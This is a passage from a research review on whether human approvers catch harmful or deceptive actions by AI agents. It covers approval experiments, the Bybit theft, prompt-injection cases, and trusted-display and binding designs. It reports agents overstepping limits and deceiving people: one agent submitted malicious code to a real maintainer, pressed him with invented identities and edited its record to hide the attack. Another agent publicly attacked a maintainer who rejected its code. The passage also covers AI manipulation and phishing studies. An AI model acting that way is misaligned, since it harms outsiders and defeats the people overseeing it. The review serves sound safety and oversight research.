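People who set rules in advance blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Of the 245 excessive actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules produced 199 prompts, of which people approved 133.

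It is less clear why they approved so many. People who had chosen "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of the excessive actions went ahead even if every automatic block is counted as a refusal. Approval fatigue doesn't explain it, because people with rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided on every action (about 11 on average, compared with 18). Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. This can't be tested with Yan's data, though participants felt in control under all three designs. People with rules even approved 24 of 56 excessive actions for which they had answered "never" in a questionnaire before the task.

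Yan assigned some participants directly to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was similar without them. The difference between the rules and the model's screening was less certain, and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Players who knew that threats were coming

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or refuse an AI coding agent's commands against the clock. The game warned players about threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw. The average player missed a third of the threats.

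Players approved only 12% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk, but 35% of the attempts to read things like stored passwords. The dangerous command they approved most often, 65% of the time, ran a script with a familiar name. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address, so most players probably didn't read the log closely.

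Wauters gives no overall false refusal rate, but players often blocked some harmless commands. They blocked one, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

Players missed about 33% of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The real gap may be even wider, since Anthropic described its commands as clearly dangerous, and players missed only 12% of the most obvious threats. A play lasted about ten decisions on average, but session length can't explain the gap because Anthropic's testers did badly even at the start of their sessions.

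The rarity of threats could account for much of the gap between players and testers. If players' criterion moved towards approval by 1.8 standard deviations, the average shift that Caruso and colleagues found in visual search, their miss rate would rise from 33% to about 91%. The players also only had to judge commands, whereas the testers were in the middle of a coding task. Players who made a mistake lost points and had to wait while the game froze for a few seconds, but testers who approved the dangerous command suffered no harm from it. Many players probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and chose to play a game about security. All of these differences favour the players, and nobody has tested their effects separately.

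Reviewers who are alert to threats can still approve dangerous actions if the prompt leaves out the evidence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. The volunteers had no other task, yet those with a conventional prompt approved 55% of the bad requests. In many cases, only the agent's earlier steps revealed the problem. For example, a file for an approved recipient might contain data that the user had said not to send.

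Another group saw the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. They approved 33% of the bad requests, but they also wrongly refused 13% of legitimate ones, compared with 8% for the conventional prompt. Their d′ was higher too, at about 1.6 instead of 1.3, so the log made people better at telling bad requests from legitimate ones, not just more suspicious. The log also took longer to read, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 39. A display that combined the relevant steps into one statement lowered wrongful approvals further, to 24%, though this drop could be due to chance.

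| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Wrongful approval rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 86% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 55% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 40% | 6% |
| Wauters | 34% | About 33% | Not reported overall |

A working programmer is probably more like Anthropic's testers than like the players. She is busy with something else, dangerous commands are rare, and nobody has just warned her about one. But unlike anyone in these tests, she could lose files and customers.

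### Looking carefully and still missing the flaw

People can also fail while they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent and submit the code once they were satisfied. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that the automatic checks caught in two others, and contained an error that the checks missed in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

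In the 71 usable results for the silent errors, participants fixed the error 28 times and handed over flawed code 43 times (61%). In 79% of the cases where they handed over flawed code, they rated their confidence in it at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but many of these checks couldn't have exposed the error. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. Participants produced evidence of the error in 35 cases, but in 5 of those they didn't recognise what it meant. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the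 error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a task with a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. If the drop is real, telling approvers that they have granted a planted request may make them more careful only briefly. A fuller review of their work may help more. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, their success with silent errors rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may also have contributed.

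The web pages an agent visits can also mislead its supervisor. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, confusing questions and false claims of scarcity. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Letting the recording play counted as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

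People avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in 4, and less often in 2. The average avoidance rate across the tasks rose from 72% to 85%. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a task's rate by nine percentage points.

The agent may be largely responsible when supervisors avoid manipulation. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other 5. Supervisors avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on average in those 11 tasks, but only 54% of the time in the other 5, compared with 33% when they did those 5 without Operator.

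Supervisors also noticed less. They reported no awareness of manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Part of their success came from stopping a task whenever the agent did something unexpected. This can protect people from a trap they haven't noticed, but it can also lead them to refuse legitimate actions. The study couldn't measure how often that happens because it included no ordinary pages.

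## Does the approver see what will actually be executed?

In most of the tests described so far, an approver could have found the problem by reading the prompt carefully and understanding it. But if the software shows one action and executes another, a careful approver can approve the wrong thing as easily as a careless one.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean state. According to an incident notice from Bybit (2025), the company was making a scheduled transfer from a cold wallet, which holds funds in long-term storage, to a hot wallet, which it uses for daily business. At least three authorised people had to sign the transfer, and they reviewed it on a web page run by another company, Safe.

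In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) report that attackers had altered the code of Safe's page so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. As far as Rivas and colleagues can tell, the page showed these signers the transfer they expected but sent their signing devices an instruction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Once three people had signed, the attackers could empty it.

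The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that a developer at Safe had earlier fallen for a social engineering attack, which gave the thieves a way into Safe's systems. They therefore didn't need to tell the signers a false story. Planted requests with a wrong amount or destination would not have revealed this weakness, because the details on the page were correct.

The signers had one more chance to notice the malicious transaction, on the screens of their hardware wallets, the small devices that hold their secret keys. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said afterwards that he hadn't checked the transaction on his device, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. A signer with enough expertise might have stopped the theft by checking, but an ordinary careful reader probably would not have. Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and malicious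 transactions might have looked on such a screen and found both hard to read. The most important difference was a code for the type of operation, and Bybit had deliberately signed a transaction with the same code as the malicious one five weeks earlier. Some devices can't display the details at all, so their owners have to sign blindly.

At Bybit, the signers signed the instruction that ran, but they thought they were signing something else. The wallet's program confirmed that their signatures matched the instruction before running it, so the binding between signature and instruction did not fail.

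Bybit (2025) said in a press release that two outside firms had found no sign of a break-in to its own infrastructure. Safe's team said in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) that outside reviewers had found no flaw in its source code or in the programs that control its wallets. Both statements can be true, because the attackers changed the copy of the page that was running, not the published source code. But Bybit was still responsible for relying on that page. Rivas and colleagues think Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that allowed only ordinary transfers and so produced messages people could read. They also suggest an independent service to check each transaction against fixed rules. In a New York Times interview, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), Zhou expressed regret and said he should have strengthened Bybit's defences sooner.

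### A misleading name on a genuine screen

An approval screen can mislead people even if nobody has tampered with it. In June 2025 Google described a series of data thefts from companies that keep their customer records in Salesforce. Callers persuaded employees to approve a connected app, an outside program with permission to use a company's Salesforce data. The app was often an altered version of Data Loader, Salesforce's own tool for moving records in bulk. In all the cases Google had seen, the thieves manipulated people rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce.

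The Hacker News' *Google Exposes Vishing Group UNC6040* (2025) reports that the attackers sometimes published the app under a different name or branding. TechNadu's *UNC6040 Targeting Salesforce via Sophisticated Vishing Campaigns* gives one such name, "My Ticket Portal". An employee who read that name carefully would probably have thought she was connecting a help-desk tool.

The approval screen was authentic, but the requester had chosen the app's name, which was the most important text on it. A trusted display would have to mark the name as the requester's claim and show separately what the app could do. That information matters because an approved app, unlike a single export, can keep retrieving records without asking again, so the employee can't know how much data she is releasing when she approves it. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the thieves took large amounts of data, could also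 reach other cloud services, and then extorted the companies.

Google describes the callers as "particularly effective" but doesn't report how many employees refused, so these thefts, like the Clorox attack, can't be used to calculate a wrongful approval rate.

### An AI agent that misleads its own user

People who use an AI agent often know what it has done only from its own reports. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the agent was compromised, so its reports could mislead users.

 

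The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI tools, and gave each person three of nine tasks. In one task, people chose a job candidate using an agent whose ranking had been skewed by hidden text in a CV. In another, an agent handling their email leaked private information and deleted the evidence. In a third, a travel agent inflated one company's price to steer people towards a competitor.

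Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked whether people had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted an attack as perceived if the person answered "yes" or "unsure", and as correctly identified if the person could also describe how it worked. Among people who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, the perception rate was 8.6% and the correct identification rate was 2.7%. The perception rate was 20% in a group that saw a reminder beside every reply, 25% in a group interrupted by an alert, and 14.1% overall.

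Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is more likely a share of tasks. They also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, which is consistent with 8.6% of tasks if many of them noticed only one attack out of three. They report two different sets of group sizes as well. The overall rate of 14.1% fits groups of 183, 60 and 60, but not the three groups of about 100 described in their methods.

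In the two coding tasks, technical professionals noticed 0% and 9.1% of the attacks, while other participants noticed 8.1% and 13.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and assume the agent is honest. That is plausible, but the sample is small. The percentages would fit about 22 professionals per task, and if their true rate were 8.1%, there would be about a 16% chance that none of the 22 noticed anything. The study is better evidence that technical skill doesn't protect people than that it makes them more vulnerable.

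We also can't tell how these rates would carry over to real work. The participants did paid tasks with nothing of their own at stake, and a tutorial had encouraged them to concentrate on the task, so they may have been less watchful than usual. On the other hand, counting "unsure" as perception makes the rates look better. Every task contained an attack, so we don't know how many people would have said "unsure" about an honest agent. The study also measured what people noticed, not what they approved, so it doesn't provide a wrongful approval rate.

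The alerts helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. A warning can't do much for users who have no practical way to see what the agent did. In the alert group, perception was 40% for a cover letter and 50% for a web search, compared with 6% and 10% in the disclaimer group. For travel booking and email, it was only 15%, compared with 8% and 9%. These figures are rough, since only about 20 people in the alert group did each task.

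### How a trusted display and binding work

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose that an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat fails the first requirement if the agent can write to that chat. An approval of a whole session fails the second because it doesn't specify an action.

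Suppose the retailer's AI agent asks to export customer records. In the design that Kodathala and colleagues built, the agent can't run the export itself. It sends the request to a gateway, a program on a separate computer. The gateway writes a complete description of the action, D, with the query, the destination and every other setting, and calculates a digest:

h = H(D)

H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of D changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another description with the same fingerprint.

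The gateway then creates the trusted display, an approval screen based on D rather than on the agent's summary. If the screen includes the agent's explanation, the gateway puts it in a separate box marked as untrusted. When the data manager approves, her phone signs a code calculated from h together with the request number and a random value used only once. The gateway checks her signature and runs the stored description D. Signing h binds her approval to D, so if the agent has meanwhile sent a version with a different destination, its digest doesn't match h and the gateway refuses to run it. The request number and random value stop anyone from reusing her signature for another export.

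Each safeguard leaves a gap that the other has to cover:

| | With binding | Without binding |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted display | The export she sees is the one that runs | She sees the right export, but someone can change it after she approves |
| Display the requester can influence | The export she signs runs, but it may not be the one she saw | Neither the screen nor her approval limits what runs |

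Bybit's approvals were bound to the action, but attackers had learned to influence the display, which is the bottom-left case. The same thing could happen to the gateway's screen. Kodathala and colleagues used a program that checks security protocols to prove that their design binds approvals correctly, but the full proof assumes that the page shows the action correctly. When they dropped this assumption, the program found an attack in which the page shows one action and the phone signs another. An approver can therefore trust a display only as much as the computer that produces it. A separate signing device can reduce this risk, but only if it shows the action in a form its owner can read.

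European law already requires a version of these safeguards for remote electronic payments. Under a 2018 regulation, which Kodathala and colleagues use as their model, the code that authorises a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both while authorising the payment, and changing either invalidates the code. If a customer approves €250 to a furniture shop and malicious software replaces the shop with another payee, the code no longer works. The rule doesn't help a customer deceived about who the payee is, because she sees the correct name and approves the payment.

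The payee and amount cover most of what matters about a payment, but an AI agent's action can have many more important details. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who sometimes overlooks differences. When the display showed only the payee and amount, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when it showed everything. Because they chose the simulated approver's error rates, the result is stronger evidence that showing everything helps than of how much it helps.

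Many tools for building AI agents don't bind an approval to the exact action approved by default. Kodathala and colleagues could test this in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one protected against only some changes, and four allowed the action to change after approval. Developers can close some of these gaps themselves, and later versions may behave differently.

### How much a trusted display helps

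Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of the display by using 15 language models as approvers. The models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless near misses, first from the agent's description and then from the trusted display. In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a report to her boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused it when the trusted display listed both recipients.

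The share of all attacks that the models refused rose from 30% to 98%. They refused none of the harmless requests based on the agent's description, but 16% based on the trusted display. Most of these refusals seem to be a side effect of the test materials, which contained placeholder text instead of real messages. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models objected to the placeholder. Without those cases, the false refusal rate would be about 2%. It might be lower still for ordinary requests, because the researchers designed the near misses to resemble attacks.

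This work has no human data, so the 0.98 is not an estimate of how often people would catch an attack. People may skip the details and read only the agent's explanation. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who always believes that explanation, 54% of attacks succeeded with or without the trusted display. Removing the explanation from the screen lowered this to 5%. The language models did equally well with and without the explanation, but nobody has tested whether people behave more like the models or the simulated approver.

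The nearest human evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who also tested a prompt that added the exact details of the pending action. People who saw these details approved 43% of the bad requests, compared with 55% for the conventional prompt, and refused 10% of the legitimate ones, compared with 8%. Only 20 people used each prompt, so the improvement could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is far smaller than the improvement among the language models. One likely reason is that in two-thirds of the bad requests, the pending action looked harmless on its own.

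### When every step looks harmless

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. While the agent works, malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. A trusted display would show all of this accurately, and binding would ensure that the approved file went to the approved recipient, but sending it would still violate the user's instruction to share only the totals.

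To catch such cases, the software has to remember where the contents of each file came from. In the system that Hossain and colleagues built, a new file inherits the origins of everything the agent used to write it. If L(z) is the set of origins of a file z, and the agent writes a new file z′ from files z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The full invoices therefore count as a source of the report for the auditor, however the agent describes it. The rule is deliberately cautious and treats a file as derived from the invoices even if the agent read them but copied nothing, so the system can raise false alarms.

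The approval screen uses this record to show the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. It displays the user's original instruction verbatim, the exact file and recipient, and a note that the file was built from the full invoice data. The approver can open the evidence for each statement, and the screen marks where evidence is missing. The approver decides whether the action breaks the instruction, and the screen doesn't display a verdict on this.

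This screen may work better than the full log, as described in the previous section, but it did no better when the harm depended on a connection across several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each display. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a connection and that a diagram might work better.

The screen also depends on the software finding the problem. In a separate test without people, the software detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. It found 95% of the violations visible in a single step and 86% of those spread over several steps. Without its memory of earlier steps, it found only 20% of the multi-step violations. When part of the activity record was missing, it found 64%.

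Hossain and colleagues also let the software block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this reduced runs with a harmful action from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. A person might add most when the software is uncertain. But approvers may come to rely on its summaries, and the researchers have not yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

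Harm can also build up across requests that are each too small to need approval, such as ten payments below the approval limit. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway adds up a user's actions over ten minutes and requires approval when the total gets too high. In their simulations, this stopped an attack that otherwise always succeeded, but an attacker who waited longer between payments might still get through.

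At a company, different people may approve different steps. Suppose the retailer's data manager approves an export of order histories without names, and a week later her deputy approves sending the same outside firm a list of customer names. If both files contain customer numbers, the firm can match every order to a person. Although both approvers saw exactly what they were releasing, neither could see the combined result unless the approval screen also showed what the firm already had.

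## Can an AI system persuade an approver on its own?

A trusted display can show an approver exactly what will run, but the requester can still argue for it. Arguing used to take a person's time, so an organisation could assume that few attackers would spend weeks trying to persuade one approver. That assumption no longer holds if AI systems can do the persuading.

### Two years of pressure on one volunteer

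XZ Utils is a free data-compression tool included in most versions of Linux. For years an unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, approved or rejected changes to it. Programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in late 2021. In 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Over the following months he gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, including the right to approve changes and publish new versions.

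In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let its owner run commands on a great many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it a month later while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second too long. By then it had spread mainly to test versions of Linux. The accounts that had complained to Collin left almost no trace elsewhere, and Cox thinks they were probably fake.

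The early patches Collin approved were sound. His mistake was to trust the person who sent them with the power to approve changes, including the backdoor, without him. Testing Collin with flawed patches in 2022 would have revealed nothing about this weakness. The attack also took more than two years, and few attackers could spend that long on one volunteer.

### An AI agent and a real maintainer

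In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code past another maintainer over about a day and a half. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

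In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent seems to have mistaken a public software project for part of the challenge. It submitted malicious code and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

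AISI urges caution in interpreting this. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, though agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering. AISI also couldn't establish how far the agent treated the setting as fictional.

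Some outsiders were not surprised by the result. Willison (2026) called it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* and said she worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. These are good reasons not to expect the same behaviour from an office assistant. They matter less to the maintainer, who would have had to deal with the same messages whatever led the agent to send them.

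AISI's report says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because it rested on human vigilance and not on a technical barrier. The report is clearly right about the reliance on vigilance, but it is harder to judge how narrow the margin was, because the report doesn't show how close the maintainer came to accepting the code. One refusal gives almost no information about the wrongful approval rate. By the calculation used earlier for 30 refusals in a row, it is compatible with a rate as high as 95%.

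The maintainer also worked in public, where others could inspect the code. A member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment, and Willison reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows someone openly warning that it contained malware. The public can't see the export requests that the retailer's data manager receives.

An AI system may also keep pressuring an approver who refuses. Anthropic describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. An approver who expects that kind of response has a reason to approve a request even if she doubts it.

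### How readily agents try

AISI and Anthropic, the model's developer, both reviewed the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). The Wilson interval would be 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

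AISI (2026) asked how far the incident was a failure of alignment, which means that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits set for it. In the technical work, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent from a summary of its earlier work and simulated everything it tried to do, so that nothing reached the internet. They then added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

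With all 16 statements included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 repeats. But when the researchers asked it in the same circumstances, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they added a section ordering it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 repeats. The uncertainty about whether the agent took the maintainer to be real may therefore matter less than it first appeared, since correct information did little to change its behavior.

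Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
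| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The low figures for Anthropic's newer models look encouraging, but those models were also much more likely to identify the exercise as a test of their alignment. The researchers can't tell whether the low figures reflect the models' usual behavior or their awareness of being tested. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it might act differently in a real setting.

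These percentages measure how often a model attempts an attack, not how often a person wrongly approves a request, because another AI model played the outside world, including any human reviewers. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, while the newer Anthropic models mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. Checks on who can open an account may therefore protect approvers by keeping some requests from reaching a maintainer.

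AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, for an outside review.

### What a conversation adds to an argument

Controlled experiments can measure how often people change their minds, which a single incident can't. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

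Each person first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked with the model for at least five exchanges, and it had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in one direction. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Afterwards everyone gave a final opinion and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a cash bonus.

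Because the cards were one-sided too, the experiments measure how much a conversation adds to a written argument. The table gives the share of people who changed sides, among those who had started out opposed to the goal, and the share of all participants who committed money:

| Outcome | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on an investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
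| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on a supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Put bonus into their investment choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Donated to a policy campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed many more opinions than actions. On investments, the share of people who changed sides was nearly 30 percentage points higher after talking to the model than after reading cards, but the share who risked their bonus was at most 10 points higher. The small differences for donations and supplement trials could be due to chance.

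Approving a request is an action, like those in the lower rows, but it doesn't require the approver to give anything up at the time. Signing the petition is therefore perhaps a closer match than giving up a bonus. Talking to the model had a real but modest effect on signing. About 34% of people signed after reading the cards, compared with 39% after talking to a model given only a goal and 40% after talking to a model told to manipulate.

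In the policy experiments, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative technique from 9% to 30%, but the model changed about the same number of minds either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. If this holds for approvers, training them to notice pressure would leave much of the danger unaddressed, because an AI system with a goal and a plausible case may persuade them just as well without pressure.

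Health was an exception, because the model with only a goal did no better there than the cards and was worse at strengthening an existing preference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on medical topics made it repetitive and dull, and participants did rate it as less knowledgeable on health. The health cards, written as reviews by other users, were also unusually effective. In most comparisons, results in India differed from those in the UK and the US, so a rate measured in one country may not apply to a company's offices in others.

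The participants were also easier to engage than an approver would be, because they had agreed to talk to the model and had to continue for at least five exchanges. A data manager can close the chat after the first message and look for the contract, but closing it is harder if the system arguing with her is the company's own AI agent and she needs it to finish her work.

### Trusting an adviser that is often wrong

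In four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to discount an AI system that misleads them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model, and could change their answers. Some advisers always argued for the correct answer, some always for the wrong one, and some were right half the time.

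People learned to tell these advisers apart only if the researchers showed them the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without it, the adviser that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time.

Approvers seldom get feedback, so most are in the same position as the second group. The data manager has no natural way to learn that an agent's explanations have been unreliable, although planted requests can provide some of that feedback.

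In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not skilled con artists. The result still counts against the idea that knowing they are dealing with a machine is enough to put people on their guard. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success.

The questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary study got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than a coin toss. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. Jones and colleagues found that advisers did better when arguing for the truth only if the participant was already very confident. An approver who has checked the supplier register and found no contract has much better reason to be confident than a student wondering about a physics puzzle. The result is more worrying for people who approve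 commands they don't fully understand, because they have little to rely on besides the agent's own explanation.

### AI-written emails and AI phone calls

Phishing studies resemble a real attack more closely, because the recipients don't know which message is the test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email. For one group, an AI system researched each person online and wrote a personal email without human help. About 54% of that group clicked the link, the same share as in the group that received emails written by human experts. In the group that received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked.

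The match with the experts is imprecise because each group had only about 25 people, and the Wilson interval for the 54% runs from about 35% to 71%. The comparison with generic emails also doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the personal research. The experts did equally well, which suggests that the research explains most of the difference. The AI mainly lowered the cost, because it could do that research without an expert.

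Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, reported that its AI agent's phishing emails were 31% less effective than its human experts' in 2023 but 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the direction is believable, given how much the models improved in those two years. In another 2025 test, Heiding and colleagues sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for them. The gap between 11% and 54% doesn't mean that AI got worse at phishing, since both the people and the emails were different.

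Phone calls used to be harder to automate, because the caller has to answer in real time. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) connected a language model to software that recognises and produces speech, and had it call 240 participants in a staged setting. About half disclosed information they were supposed to protect, as did a third of those the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls.

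*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners judged a cloned voice to belong to the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and recognised AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. A help-desk agent who knows the director's voice therefore can't use it as proof of who is calling.

All of these studies measured clicks or disclosures rather than approvals of consequential actions. In the SIM-swap audit, staff granted most requests from callers who only followed a simple script, which gives a rough idea of what an automated caller could achieve. An AI system wouldn't need to be especially persuasive to do the same. An employer could test this directly and fairly simply by randomly assigning planted requests to human testers or an AI system and comparing the wrongful approval rates.

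### When attempts and endorsements become cheap

The clearest change for approvers is that an attacker using AI can make more attempts. Suppose an approver grants 1% of well-made false requests. By the earlier formula for independent tries, an attacker with time to approach five such people has about a 5% chance of success, while an AI system that approaches a hundred has a 63% chance. A 1% wrongful approval rate may therefore be tolerable in the first case but not in the second.

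Automated attempts are easy to notice when there are many of them, though. If a hundred people at one company receive similar requests, somebody will probably report one, and the security team can warn the rest. An automated attacker gains most against approvers who never talk to each other, such as the volunteers who maintain thousands of separate software projects.

It is less certain that an AI system could repeat the XZ Utils attack, which depended on patiently doing good work for a long time. The agent in the AISI incident persisted for a day and a half, and other people saw through it. But an AI system that could sustain a false identity for two years could presumably sustain many at once. Maintainers would then need to base approval rights on something other than a record of useful patches and polite emails.

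Invented supporters weaken another common check, whether other people support a request. Collin heard from several people who seemed to want the same thing, and the AISI agent used a second identity to vouch for its code. Approvers reasonably treat such support as evidence. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that someone vouches for 30% of good requests. If attackers need real accomplices, perhaps only 10% of bad requests have a supporter, so an endorsement triples the odds that a request is good. If attackers can invent a supporter for every bad request, an endorsement cuts those odds by more than two-thirds. Approvers should then count support only from people they can identify independently of the request.

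## Do training, expertise and warnings make approvers harder to persuade?

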